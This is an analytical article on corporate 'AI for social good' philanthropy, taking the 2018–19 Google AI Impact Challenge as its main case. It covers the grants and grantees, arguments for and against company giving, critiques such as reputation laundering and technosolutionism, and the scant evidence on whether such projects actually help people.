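# Criticism of corporate AI for good programmes and the Google AI Impact Challenge

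## The Google AI Impact Challenge and the case for company giving

AI for good, or AI for social good, usually refers to projects that apply artificial intelligence to social, humanitarian or environmental problems, and to the programmes that support them. Typical projects forecast floods, scan medical images or translate for refugees. Technology companies fund many of them and often add in-kind support (staff time, software or free use of the company's computers). Supporters see the programmes as a way to bring scarce expertise to organisations that could not otherwise afford it. Critics suspect that they do more for the companies' image and markets than for people in need. The main case here is the Google AI Impact Challenge, a $25 million competition of 2018 and 2019. Microsoft and Amazon already had similar schemes, as Dosu (2018) noted in *Google's AI Impact Challenge sets aside $25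 million for social good projects*. But Google published its application form, its selection criteria and a long account of the proposals it received, so outsiders can follow how it chose among them.

### How the Challenge worked

Google launched the Challenge on 29 October 2018 at its offices in Sunnyvale, California. *After Its Tough Year in A.I., Google Is Giving $25 Million* (Detrick, 2018) described the launch as following a string of efforts to clean up the company's reputation in AI. Google's launch post, *AI for Social Good*, presented the Challenge as the open half of a larger programme. In the other half, Google's own researchers were already working on flood forecasts, whale protection and famine prediction. The company conceded that it was "far from having all the answers" and invited outsiders to propose the problems.

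Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, ran and funded the competition. Nonprofits, universities and social enterprises could apply, and so could ordinary businesses if their project had a charitable purpose. Google expected to make grants of roughly $500,000 to $2 million, lasting 12 to 36 months. The application form was short for grants of that size. Google's application guide estimated that it would take one to two hours to complete. Most answers were limited to 150 words, and all had to be in English.

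By the deadline in January 2019, Google had received 2,602 applications from 119 countries. A third came from the United States. Health was the largest field, with 27% of proposals, followed by the environment with 16% and education with 12%. More than half of the applicants had fewer than 25 employees, and 55% of the nonprofits among them had never used AI.

More than 200 technical and subject experts from inside and outside Google reviewed the proposals. DataKind (2018), a data science nonprofit, announced that it would help to vet them and then support the winners. An international panel made the final choice. In May 2019, at its annual developer conference, Google named 20 grantees. About one applicant in 130 received a grant, and the average grant was $1.25 million.

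In addition to the $25 million in cash, grantees received coaching from Google's AI specialists, credit and consulting from Google Cloud (the business that rents out the company's computing power), and a place in an accelerator, a fixed course of training and mentoring like those investors offer start-ups. Google (2019) described the accelerator as a six-month programme under its Launchpad team, beginning in San Francisco the week after the announcement.

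Reviewers judged each proposal on five criteria, including potential for impact, which meant a clear path to significant real-world change, grounded in research about both the problem and the proposed solution. Feasibility covered the plan, the team, access to a useful dataset and an honest account of the biggest risks. Scalability meant that the project could grow or serve as a model for others. Responsibility meant having a plan for dealing with ethical concerns and being consistent with the AI Principles, Google's own ethical rules.

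The remaining criterion, appropriate use of AI, exists in two versions. Applicants read in the guide that their proposal should apply AI to the issue at hand, which almost any entry would do. Google later published a much stricter version, under which AI should make possible a solution that would not otherwise exist. The application form did push applicants towards the stricter version, as it included a question about how they would solve the problem without AI.

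All five criteria concern applicants' plans. Google asked applicants how they would measure success, but the quality of their answer was not a separate criterion, and they could skip the question about how they would know whether the AI system itself had worked.

Three of the winners show the range of projects. WattTime (2019), an environmental nonprofit in California, received $1.7 million to measure carbon emissions from all the world's large power plants by satellite and publish the results. It worked with the Carbon Tracker Initiative and aimed to replace expensive monitors at the plants, according to an interview in Google's *An environmental nonprofit takes on AI "sprint week"*. The American University of Beirut proposed a mobile application that would send farmers irrigation schedules based on weather and farm data. The Trevor Project, which supports young LGBTQ people in crisis, wanted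 software that would estimate a person's risk of suicide from their language. A poor irrigation schedule wastes water, while a wrong estimate of suicide risk could delay help to someone in danger.

The full list, with the purpose of each project as Google described it in 2019:

| Grantee | Country | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| American University of Beirut | Lebanon | Better irrigation for farmers with few resources |
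| Colegio Mayor de Nuestra Señora del Rosario | Colombia | Detecting illegal mines in satellite images |
| Crisis Text Line | United States | Matching people in crisis to counsellors faster |
| Eastern Health | Australia | Finding suicide trends in ambulance records |
| Fondation MSF | France | Helping medical staff choose the right antibiotic |
| Full Fact | United Kingdom | Trend-monitoring tools for fact checkers |
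| Gringgo Indonesia Foundation | Indonesia | Image recognition to raise plastic recycling rates |
| Hand Talk | Brazil | Translating Portuguese into Brazilian Sign Language |
| HURIDOCS | Switzerland | Searching legal documents for human rights lawyers |
| Makerere University | Uganda | Tracking and forecasting air pollution in Kampala |
| New York University | United States | Improving the city fire department's response |
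| Nexleaf Analytics | United States | Predicting whether vaccines remain usable in transit |
| Pennsylvania State University | United States | Landslide warnings |
| Quill.org | United States | Writing feedback for low-income students |
| Rainforest Connection | United States | Detecting threats to rainforests by sound |
| Skilllab | Netherlands | Matching refugees' skills to European jobs |
| TalkingPoints | United States | Translation between teachers and parents |
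| The Trevor Project | United States | Estimating suicide risk among LGBTQ youth |
| Wadhwani AI | India | Pest control for farmers |
| WattTime | United States | Measuring power plant emissions by satellite |

Nine of the 20 are American, a somewhat larger share than among the applicants.

### What Google learned from the applications

On 10 September 2019 Google published *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence*, a report on what its reviewers had seen. The report is fairly candid for a company promoting AI. The first of its seven findings is that machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, is not always the right answer. Several applicants wanted to use deep learning, a form of machine learning that needs a lot of data, to match people from an underserved group with suitable legal information. Google's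 reviewers thought a simple system of written rules would do the job faster and more cheaply, and be easier to explain to users. Other proposals asked for things that machine learning could not yet do.

Many applicants with good data and expertise had no plan for putting their results to use. Several proposed using satellite images to map damage from earthquakes, fires and floods in real time, but had not arranged to pass the maps to anyone who could send help. Google saw this problem particularly in academic proposals, where professors had concentrated on the research and technical work.

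Risk was another weak point. Some applicants had detailed procedures for testing their data for bias and protecting personal information, while others agreed that responsibility mattered but had no plan for it. Google said that organisations want to prioritise responsibility "but don't know how". The problem is hardest when the data come from vulnerable people. Applicants asked, for instance, how to obtain meaningful consent from people who move often or have little experience with digital technology.

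Applicants' access to data also varied by field. Hospitals and schools routinely collect records, but groups working on disasters or poverty often had little data to train a system on. More than 70% of proposals relied on existing AI software, so most applicants were mainly short of people to clean data and keep systems running. Even the most mature organisations underestimated that work. Partnerships between charities and technical organisations produced the most complete applications. Many proposals duplicated one another, including more than 30 to identify and manage agricultural pests.

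All of this evidence is about applications. The report could not have included results because it appeared four months after Google named the grantees, when the accelerator was still running and even the shortest grants had most of their term left. It also covers only organisations that heard about an English-language competition and chose to enter, as Google acknowledged. Within those limits it is useful, partly because Google had little reason to exaggerate the faults of proposals it had invited.

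### The case for company giving

Defenders of these programmes begin with what nonprofits lack. A week before the deadline, Fuller (2019), then president of Google.org, listed three obstacles that kept nonprofits from using AI in *Google AI Impact Challenge*: finding talent, getting relevant data, and deploying and sustaining a system once it exists. Large technology companies have engineers and money. Some applicants to the Challenge had told Google that they could not compete with private employers for technical staff, which suggests that lending engineers may help in a way that a modest cash grant would not.

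Brigitte Hoyer Gosselink, who designed the Challenge, gave an example in an interview with the nonprofit consultant Beth Kanter. Google.org had placed a team of Google employees for six months at Thorn, an organisation that fights child sexual abuse and uses AI to find suspicious patterns in online advertisements. Gosselink said Thorn had used AI and Google.org's resources to identify close to 9,000 traffickers and 28,000 victims to the police. The numbers are impressive, but she did not estimate how many Thorn would have found without the help.

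Gosselink's other argument was about who sets the agenda. She told Kanter (2018), in *Brigitte Hoyer Gosselink on the Google AI Impact Challenge*, that the purpose was to let organisations on the front line apply AI "to the problems that they know best". This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that engineers look for problems to suit their tools. Makerere University chose air pollution in Kampala, HURIDOCS chose the paperwork of human rights lawyers, and Google selected among such proposals. But Google required every proposal to involve AI, so a charity whose best idea was to hire more caseworkers had no reason to apply.

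Applicants did not have to use Google's products either. Gosselink said so, and the application form supports this, since it let applicants select AI tools from Microsoft and Amazon as well as Google's TensorFlow. Google.org also asks its grantees to release their work as open source where they can do so responsibly, so that other organisations can reuse it without paying. However, the computing credits were for Google Cloud, so a grantee that preferred another supplier would have had to give them up.

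By 2025 the argument had become more urgent. In *Nonprofits are solving 21st century problems*, Maggie Johnson, who heads Google.org, and Shannon Farley, who runs Fast Forward, an organisation that supports technology nonprofits, warned that nonprofits were "at risk of being left behind" (Johnson and Farley, 2025). They wrote that a nonprofit needs capital to prove that its technology works, but needs that proof to raise capital. In a Fast Forward survey supported by Google.org, 84% of nonprofits that build on AI said funding would help them most to develop it further. Johnson and Farley also reported that reach, the number of people a project touches, rises steeply with budget. The median was just under 2,000 people for the smallest organisations, half a million for those with budgets above $1 million, and 7 million above $5 million. These reach figures are weak evidence because bigger organisations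 serve more people whatever technology they use, and reach doesn't measure whether anything changed for those people.

A better argument for company giving is that other funders may not pay for the same work. In *The Philanthropic Reset*, a 2025 white paper from Google and Fast Forward, Johnson, McLaughlin and colleagues put much of the blame for nonprofits' lack of technology on other funders. Many foundations cap grantees' spending on overheads, which rules out engineers' salaries and cloud computing bills. One-year grants favour quick fixes over systems that take years to build. More than half of foundations spend less than 5% of their budget on technology, and 45% of nonprofits say they spend too little on it. If that picture is right, company money pays for work that no one else was about to fund. Johnson and colleagues added that people who worry about the misuse of AI should also count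 "missed use", such as crops that farmers could have planned better or diseases that clinics could have caught sooner.

These writers work for the donor or for an organisation it supports, but more independent observers accept much of the premise. Keosha Varela wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2026 that arguably no group needed free AI tools and expert staff more than nonprofits, which face both cuts in foreign aid and growing demand. Varela still urged nonprofits to examine the terms before accepting. Their shortage of money and engineers is a good reason to help them, but a given organisation may need another kind of help more than AI. Google's own reviewers had found that many applicants were mistaken about whether AI was what they most needed.

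### The scale of giving in 2026

Google.org has kept the format of its 2019 challenge and increased the sums. In June 2025, *Here's the next cohort of the Google.org Accelerator* (Carter, 2025) announced $30 million for 20 organisations working with generative AI, which produces text and images, along with six months of training and free technical help. A further $30 million followed for projects that improve public services. Google.org's *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge* lists the 15 winners, all of which work with government bodies. Code for America, for instance, wants to speed up free tax filing for low-income households, and TOJIL aims to clear a backlog of cases with state prosecutors in Oaxaca, Mexico. In October 2026, *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs* (Johnson, 2026) announced another $36 million for scientific research. The average award in each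 of the three rounds is between $1.5 million and just over $2 million.

Jeff Warner (2026), who directs sponsored projects at the University of California, Irvine, told researchers there that applicants to the Google.org Impact Challenge had to agree to nonstandard provisions. The University of California could not accept Google's terms, so its researchers were ineligible for two upcoming calls.

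The newer AI companies now give on a larger scale. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, committed an initial $150 million to Claude Corps, six times the cash in the 2019 Challenge. Most of the help comes as people, whom Gamboa (2026) described as coaches in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*. Anthropic plans to place 1,000 early-career fellows with at least 400 American nonprofits for a year each, on a salary of $85,000. It scheduled the first 100 to start in October 2026. Anthropic said it was doing this because firms building this technology have a responsibility to share its benefits and to invest in the workers who absorb the disruption. The fellows train on Claude, whereas Gosselink had assured Challenge applicants that they could use whatever tools they liked.

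The OpenAI Foundation, the philanthropic body linked to the maker of ChatGPT, has taken a different approach with its People-First AI Fund, which began in 2025 with $50 million and drew nearly 3,000 applicants. According to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, $40.5 million went to 208 American community organisations as unrestricted grants, about $195,000 each on average. The remaining $9.5 million went mainly to health projects. For 2026 the foundation added $50 million, again mostly unrestricted, and promised in *Committing to communities* that an applicant's choice of AI tools would not affect its decisions.

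A pledge Anthropic made in October 2026 could exceed all of these many times over. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. At the $965 billion valuation in Gamboa's headline, that stake would be worth about $48 billion. Anthropic mentioned large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses.

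## What critics say about purpose, definitions and reputation

Before the Challenge opened, critics were already asking who decides what counts as good. On 10 October 2018, 19 days before Google's launch event, Mark Latonero published a report proposing a standard that no technology company had written. Latonero was a researcher at Data & Society, an American institute that studies the social effects of data and automation.

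### Human rights as a firmer standard

Latonero (2018), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argued that human rights should serve as a "North Star" for people who build and regulate AI. Governments have already written these rights into treaties, and the rights protect each individual in every country. The word "good" has no such legal basis and does not guarantee protection to each person, which matters when a project helps many people and harms a few. Suppose a hospital gives engineers patients' records to train a system that spots disease earlier. The project looks good overall because most patients gain, but a human rights lawyer would still ask whether the patients agreed, what could happen to someone whose records leaked, and who would remedy any harm.

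Latonero wanted technology companies to keep in touch with civil society groups and researchers where their systems are used, especially in places with serious human rights concerns, to spot risks and respond. He also wanted them to carry out human rights impact assessments, which are studies of whose rights a project could harm and how to prevent or remedy the harm. Companies should repeat these assessments throughout an AI system's life, since a tool that is harmless in a pilot may become harmful when a police force or ministry adopts it.

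He acknowledged that much work remained. Lawyers, social scientists and engineers would have to work together to turn human rights principles into product designs, because the principles are not technical specifications. Scholars would have to work out how to resolve conflicts between rights. Rights are also more useful for ruling projects out than for choosing between harmless ones, so Google would still have had to decide whether cleaner air in Kampala mattered more than sign language in Brazil.

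Latonero also engaged with the industry he criticised. In April 2018 he organised a workshop on AI and human rights at Data & Society, and van Veen and Cath (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, listed large technology companies among the participants.

In November 2019 Latonero wrote an essay for Wired about AI for good itself. Data & Society described its subject as how the best intentions can go wrong when people put "AI for good" into practice. *Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) summarises the essay more fully. By this account, Latonero criticised technosolutionism, the habit of treating a social or political problem as one that technology can solve. He thought companies might mean well but often could not acquire the expertise and local knowledge that complex social problems demand.

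His example was TrailGuard AI, a camera system from the chipmaker Intel. Arora (2021) explained in *AI isn't going to save us* that it photographs suspected poachers and alerts park rangers. Few people object to saving elephants, but the photographs can identify individuals, and someone who walks past a camera in a nature reserve may be a poacher or just collecting firewood. Rangers and courts, which Intel does not control, decide what happens to that person. Arora warned that such projects risk repeating a history of "self-defined goodness".

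The Challenge partly avoided the problem of local knowledge because applicants proposed projects in their own fields, but it did not avoid the problem of definition.

### An undefined good

Jared Moore made the fullest case about definitions. Unusually for a critic, he worked at one of the 20 grantees, Wadhwani AI in Mumbai. Four months after the award, Moore (2019) complained in *AI for Not Bad* that people who use the phrase "AI for social good" rarely say what makes a project good. Most of them, he wrote, count a project as good if it concerns health, poverty or the climate, or if a nonprofit runs it.

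Moore called this the domain definition and showed how broad it is. A centre for AI and social good at the University of Southern California worked on predicting crime. Ben Green, a critic whom Moore cites, argued that the project supported racist and oppressive policing. The World Food Programme, which feeds people in emergencies, partnered with Palantir, a data company that had built crime prediction systems for governments. Fighting hunger clearly fits the definition, but the choice of partner caused an outcry among groups that campaign for responsible use of data. According to Bondi and colleagues, Green pointed out elsewhere that the label is broad enough to cover both police reform and predictive policing.

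The phrase "for good" was already vague when technology companies adopted it. Aula and Bowles (2023), in *Stepping back from Data and AI for Good*, traced it to volunteers who offered their data skills to nonprofits in 2011. Their group became DataKind, which later helped to vet the Challenge. Universities took up the phrase, then the United Nations, and in 2018 Google. The early promoters left its meaning loose on purpose, which allowed each later promoter to include whatever suited its own programme.

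The vagueness gives most power to whoever pays. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet, in *‘AI for Social Good,’ is everywhere, but who is it good for?*, noted that the intended beneficiaries usually do not pay for the AI, so there is a high risk that nobody addresses the needs of marginalised people. They also described "ethics shopping", in which a firm looks through the many published sets of principles and picks those that justify what it already does.

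As MIT Media Lab's *Beware corporate machinewashing of AI* noted, Challenge proposals had to follow seven AI Principles that Google wrote itself, beginning with "Be Socially Beneficial". That phrase would have told applicants little about what Google meant by good, and Google remained free to rewrite the list.

Moore offered his own definition of a good project. It should give people, particularly marginalised people, more real opportunities, address the conditions that hold them back, and do at least as well as other projects that use similar resources. His example was a smartphone application that screens babies for birth defects, designed with a West African community that has little access to health care. The application would qualify if spending the same money on training medical staff would have achieved less.

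Moore weighed any such benefit against the burdens that AI projects impose on others. Training large models uses a lot of energy, and low-paid workers label the data. People also reuse data for purposes other than the original one. For example, officials collected information to help distribute resources to people on parole, and others later used it to predict who would reoffend. Because few projects account for all these burdens, Moore proposed calling the field "AI for not bad".

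The new name was unlikely to catch on, but Moore's demand that each project commit to a definition is sensible and hard to meet. In *No, AI is not for social good*, a 2019 opinion piece in VentureBeat, he wrote that he was confident that Wadhwani AI's own project, which helps small farmers identify pests, does good. The piece does not compare the project with other ways of spending the money on the same farmers, although his definition calls for that comparison.

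### Whether the UN's goals can serve as a definition

One reply is that a public definition already exists. In 2015 the members of the United Nations adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending hunger to protecting the oceans. Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and other researchers have used them as a benchmark for AI for good. No company wrote the goals, and each has detailed targets that outsiders can use to check progress. A funder that adopts them has less freedom to decide for itself what counts as good.

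The United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals may rule out very little. Google reported in *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence* that the proposals it received touched all 17. This means that every goal attracted a proposal, though a few proposals may have matched no goal. But the goals are so broad that it is hard to think of a plausible application that would match none of them. The developer of a system for predicting crime, for example, could claim that it serves the goal on peace, justice and strong institutions. Because the goals are a list of topics, they have the same fault as Moore's domain definition.

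Cowls and colleagues add a condition that makes the benchmark work better. According to Aula and Bowles's summary of their definition, AI for social good should also avoid creating or worsening harm and inequality. This condition can exclude a project, which the topics almost never do. But someone has to judge the harm, which again raises Latonero's question of whose rights are at stake and who has checked.

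The goals also help show what funders neglect. *AI for social good and the corporate capture of global development* (Iazzolino and Stremlau, 2024) cites a review by Cowls and colleagues in which health attracted the most projects, while gender equality and peace and justice attracted very few. One could fairly ask a company that claims to support the goals why its grants cluster around some of them.

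Bondi and colleagues would let the people a project affects define "good". They ask whether the project widens what those people are able to do and be, an idea from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A contact-tracing app may protect public health but invade privacy, and groups will weigh the two differently. This approach is more demanding and slower than checking a project against a list of goals, and Bondi and colleagues recognise that members of a community disagree. A funder running a competition with thousands of entries could realistically ask for this kind of assessment only from a shortlist.

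### Technical answers to political problems

Software may be poorly suited to achieving even a well-defined good. Holzmeyer, a sociologist, argued that AI for good programmes often describe social problems in technical terms from the start and imply that the solution is more or better data. Her main example was health, where researchers distinguish "downstream" measures, such as treating illness, from "upstream" ones that change the conditions that make people ill, such as bad housing. An AI system that reads scans is a downstream measure, and if it attracts the money and attention, the bad housing does not improve.

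Iazzolino and Stremlau reached a similar view from more than 30 interviews with donors, officials, aid workers and technology executives between 2017 and 2022. They argue that companies take the politics out of development. Once people describe poverty or school attendance as a shortage of data, the experts who matter are those who can process data, and people stop discussing who holds power.

IBM's Project Lucy, which the company unveiled in Nairobi in 2014, shows how this can go wrong. Its researchers wanted to fix patchy records of school attendance and considered using face recognition to record which pupils came. The idea met problems before a pilot had begun. The scanning was unreliable and the students disliked it. School leaders also objected because each school's funding depended on its number of students, and better technology would not have removed that reason to resist an accurate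 count.

Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, extended the criticism to the UN's goals. She told the AI Now Institute in 2026 that eliminating hunger or violence against women takes political will, negotiation and restructuring existing systems, none of which an AI tool can supply. She said the tools also carry inequalities, because developers build them from data that contain society's stereotypes.

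Critics cite a harsher example against Microsoft than Project Lucy, because this system was put into use. In the Argentine province of Salta, the authorities worked with Microsoft on a system to predict which girls were likely to become pregnant as teenagers. Its promoters claimed it was 86% accurate. Hernández Jurado and Maitra (2025), in *The ‘AI for Good’ Agenda*, argued that it treated teenage pregnancy as a matter of individual prediction, drew attention away from sex education, contraception, poverty and schooling, and increased surveillance of girls, particularly in rural areas. Microsoft also gained access to information about the girls' characteristics and circumstances.

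Even if the accuracy figure were correct, it would be little evidence that the tool was useful. If one girl in ten became pregnant, a system that predicted no pregnancies at all would be right 90% of the time and help nobody. Judging the tool would require knowing how many of the girls it flagged later became pregnant, how many pregnancies it missed, and above all what officials did with the list. Its accuracy would be the same whether they offered the girls free contraception or sent a disapproving official to visit them.

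Hernández Jurado and Maitra report that supporters of the Salta project included organisations and politicians who openly opposed abortion, and that it was announced in 2018, while Argentina was debating whether to decriminalise abortion. They concluded that the timing revealed the project's political basis. The supporters' stated views are much better evidence for that than the date. It is less clear how much Microsoft is to blame, since it supplied technology and prestige to a project whose local backers had their own aims.

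Defenders can answer that a tool may help without curing root causes. Doctors treat lung disease while governments argue about air pollution, and few people think the doctors should stop. Several Challenge projects are similarly modest. Fondation MSF's tool for choosing antibiotics would not build laboratories, but it could still get a patient the right drug. The critics accept this in places. Hernández Jurado and Maitra praise drone mapping of deforestation in Borneo and an activist's map of murdered women in Mexico that challenged the government's lack of openness. Birhane admires small groups that build technology for their own communities and never call it AI for social good.

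The main disagreement is about whether the tool displaces something better. According to Bondi and colleagues, Green worries that describing work as "good" steers researchers towards small improvements in existing systems and away from larger reforms. This objection seems weak when applied to a grant from Google, which would not otherwise have spent the money on something like land reform. The grant does take up staff time that the charity could have spent pursuing reform, but a charity rarely has the power to carry it out.

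A government does have that power. Salta's government could have spent more on sex education and contraception, but a prediction system gave it something to announce instead. The objection is therefore much stronger against companies that sell or donate AI to public authorities than against those that support a sign language translator. Some grants fall in between, such as the one to a Colombian grantee that planned to find illegal mines in satellite images. This is useful if the authorities want to close the mines but don't know where they are. More images won't help if the authorities already know and the obstacle is political.

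### Reputation laundering

The most suspicious critics think that the projects' results hardly matter to the companies. They accuse the companies of reputation laundering, or using good works to improve a public image that other conduct has damaged. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet use the related term "ethics washing" for activities that look ethical but have political or commercial motives. Birhane argues that the "AI for good" label lets companies answer a growing backlash by pointing to something good that AI does. *Beware corporate machinewashing of AI*, published by MIT Media Lab in the year the Challenge launched, coined the term "machinewashing" for campaigns that create an illusion of positive change.

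The accusation is that a company does something that angers the public or its own employees, then pays for admirable work, ideally with the same technology, and publicises it. Journalists, staff and politicians begin to associate the technology with flood warnings instead of weapons. Because they think better of the company, they press less hard for regulation or reform, and it carries on with the conduct that caused the trouble. The last step makes this worse than ordinary publicity. A company that gives generously and also stops the offending conduct has earned at least some of its improved reputation.

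Google's timing fits the accusation well. In 2018 employees resigned over a Pentagon contract that, according to Detrick, facilitated the use of drones. Google published its AI Principles in June. In October it withdrew an application for another Pentagon contract, partly because it feared the work would not fit the principles. It launched the Challenge at the end of that month.

The timing also fits other explanations. Google already had research projects of this kind, its rivals had their own schemes, and the United Nations had adopted the phrase "AI for good" the year before. Google might well have launched something similar without the protests. To establish the motive, one would want to know when its managers first proposed the competition, what they expected to gain, and whether the protests changed its size or date. People also act from mixed motives. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti,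 Google.org sent a team and equipment to help restore communications. In Iazzolino and Stremlau's view, the disaster gave American technology companies a chance to improve their credentials and try out ambitious projects quickly, but Haitians needed working communications whatever the companies' reasons.

Whether a programme is cynical or sincere does not determine whether it improves a company's image or distracts people from serious misconduct. The sequence of events does not show whether opinion of Google changed. Finding out would require comparing what people thought of the company before and after they heard about the grants, and checking whether they became less willing to criticise or regulate it. The early coverage was not all favourable to Google, since Detrick's article reported the controversy along with the grants.

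The best reply to the accusation that Google only wanted to look better is that it also changed its conduct. It withdrew from a Pentagon competition, giving up a chance of real business, when it could have kept the bid and still announced the grants. This is a fair point about 2018, but it is less reassuring about later years, because Google wrote the principles and also decides what they forbid.

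A company's motives don't matter to a farmer who gets a better irrigation schedule, as defenders sometimes point out. But if the gift weakens opposition to some other harmful activity, the people harmed are not the people helped, and counting satisfied grantees will not reveal the harm. *The Perils of ‘Tech for Good’ Lie in its Politics of Helping* connects help with harm in the case of refugees and other people in poorer countries. It argues that the companies offering them humanitarian help also use them as labour, through contractors who let the companies avoid responsibility.

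Gifts could also give companies influence more directly, by making nonprofits reluctant to criticise a donor or willing to repeat its views to regulators. Iazzolino and Stremlau found technology companies well placed in policy discussions in Africa through partnerships, think tanks, forums and charitable projects. Their interviews show that the companies have access, but not how much of it comes from donations rather than lobbying, technical expertise or size. Moore's case is slight evidence against the concern. While working for a grantee, he published a paper attacking the label under which Google had made the grant, and in VentureBeat he named Google among the companies that had failed to justify it. But he was one employee and an academic author, so his example is little evidence of how a charity director hoping for a second grant would act. A better test would compare what grantees told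 regulators before and after their grants with what similar organisations without company money said over the same period.

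## Whether the projects help people, and how anyone would know

Seven years after the Google AI Impact Challenge, there is still little evidence about whether it improved anyone's life, partly because people use "success" to mean at least four different things.

Model accuracy is how often a system gives the right answer when its developers test it. Deployment means people have started using the system in their work. Reach, which Johnson and Farley used, is the number of people a project touches. Effect is the difference between what happened with the project and what would have happened without it. Only effect shows whether a project helped, and it is usually the hardest of the four to measure.

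Suppose, for example, that a model predicts 90% of past floods correctly and a disaster agency adopts it. The agency sends a warning to 1,000,000 people. Of those, 50,000 read it, and 2,500 move to safety who would not have moved otherwise. The project's backers could truthfully say that it reached a million people, but it changed what only 2,500 of them did, or one person for every 400 warnings. Those people left home unnecessarily if the river never floods, but if it does, moving them to safety is an excellent result for the price of some text messages.

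The agency can easily count the messages, but it can't find the 2,500 by counting everyone who moved. Perhaps 10,000 readers moved, but most of them could see the river rising and would have gone anyway. To find the 2,500, the agency needs to know what similar people did without a warning. The most reliable method is a controlled trial, in which chance decides which villages get the service. Nobody should withhold flood warnings just to run an experiment, but few programmes can start everywhere at once, and a lottery is a fair way to decide which villages go first.

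### What Google.org counts

Most of the figures Google.org publishes are about reach. It announced that the 21 organisations in its 2024 accelerator expected to reach more than 30 million beneficiaries over three years. By Google.org's *Impact Report 2025*, the number of organisations had grown to 41, and they projected 45 million beneficiaries by 2028. Both figures are the organisations' own forecasts, and a "beneficiary" could be a child who learns to read with an AI tutor or someone who tries a chatbot once.

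Google.org also says that since 2017 its grantees, with or without AI, have reached 28 million students with computer science skills and helped more than 140 million people in moments of crisis. The figures come from Google.org's internal records and the grantees' own reports. Grantees have a reason to give a donor good news, and no outside body appears to have checked the totals.

One claim comes closer to measuring the projects' effects. Organisations told Google.org that AI cut the time they needed to achieve their goals by more than two thirds on average, and their costs by half. This compares working with AI to working without it, but the organisations presumably had to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. They may also have reached their goals sooner because Google had lent them a team of engineers, which would have helped with or without AI.

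Google.org has given better evidence for another programme. It reports that children in Britain who took its online safety lessons were twice as likely to show an improved understanding of the subject as children who had not. Google.org doesn't explain how it chose the two groups, and the lessons are not an AI project. But unlike the 45 million figure, this result compares people who took part with people who did not.

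Reach figures still have some use, because they are cheap to collect and a project that reaches few people directly will rarely help many. They also let readers work out the cost per person. The two accelerator rounds cost $50 million in cash, or just over a dollar for each projected beneficiary. Even a small average benefit would justify that spending, but someone still has to show that the average benefit is more than zero.

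### Why working models go unused

Many projects never reach anyone. Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Come to us first*, interviewed 16 people from nonprofits, international organisations and government bodies about 14 AI for good projects. The interviewees' organisations had partnered with universities, companies and short fellowship programmes. Only two of the projects had been deployed.

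Time and money were common obstacles. One organisation applied to a technology company for help and submitted several ideas. The company picked one that was not the organisation's priority and paid for three months of work by a student team, who built a model to analyse policy documents. The team published a paper about it, but nobody used the model. Staff at a Kenyan nonprofit measured grass about a thousand times to train a system to judge pasture from satellite images. Technical support stopped when the funding ended after a year, before they had a working tool.

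The partners also wanted different things. University researchers need publications, and a more accurate model helps them publish. A New Zealand organisation working on Indigenous languages cared about how many people in the community used its model, but the partnership produced papers instead. High accuracy could also be misleading. When students showed a Chilean official a model that was right more than 90% of the time, the official suspected overfitting, meaning the model had learned the quirks of its training data and would do worse on new cases.

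Sometimes the obstacle was public distrust. An Indian health worker who helped to test a phone service for mothers found that people were afraid to give out their numbers because fraudsters had posed as health programmes. Staff had to visit people to win their trust, which improving the model would not have done.

The two projects that reached deployment were fairly modest. One was a chatbot that answered farmers' questions and saved staff time. The other helped government agencies spot misinformation during elections using linear regression, a statistical method far older than modern AI. In both cases the organisation started with a definite need and helped choose the solution. Lin and colleagues suggest that this kind of leadership makes projects more likely to succeed, and their sample gives the idea some support. Both deployed projects were among the seven that the organisations had initiated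 themselves, and none of the other seven reached deployment. But five of the seven that organisations initiated were not deployed either, so starting with a real need is not enough. This matters for the Challenge because its applicants also proposed their own projects.

Two out of 14 is not a reliable estimate of how often such projects succeed. The researchers contacted 50 organisations, heard back from 14, and found others through referrals. They searched reports and English-language websites, which probably favoured better-known and more successful projects. But people with a grievance may have been keener to talk, some projects were still running, and some participants had never expected a finished product. The researchers did not name the organisations, so readers can't tell whether any had a grant from Google. They also did not measure what the two deployed tools did for farmers or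 voters.

Many participants still thought the work had been worthwhile. They had come to understand their problem better, learned about the technology or gained publicity that helped with the next grant application. These things benefit an organisation, and a donor might reasonably pay for them, but they are a poor substitute for what the projects had promised the public.

### What funders ask for

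Funders may encourage this pattern by what they reward. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) analysed 35 calls for proposals and grant announcements from 23 funders, published between 2017 and 2025 and worth about $410 million in total. It placed their contents on a spectrum from "techno-centric" approaches, which treat new technology as the main thing a problem needs, to approaches that give equal weight to local knowledge. The techno-centric approaches closely resemble the technosolutionism that Latonero criticised.

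They placed much of the Challenge's application guide towards the techno-centric end. They argued that the criteria focused on deploying an AI model and on having the data and technical skill to build it. The guide suggested measuring progress by speed, accuracy, cost or scalability. It asked for partners and experts in the field, but mainly to help with implementation, after the problem and solution had been chosen.

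Other funders have asked more of applicants. The Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, required teams competing for its African mental health prize to include people who had experienced mental illness, and gave 10% of the marks for involving communities. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, asked applicants to share the benefits with the people who supplied the data. However, none of the 35 documents mentioned training applicants to work with communities.

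The criticism of Google is fair but incomplete. Lin and colleagues leave responsibility out of their list of the Challenge's criteria, although Google's published criteria included it. But that criterion did not give the people affected any say in what a project was for. Google seems to have noticed this problem itself. In *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence*, it advised projects to involve potential users "early and often" and told funders to check for this before paying.

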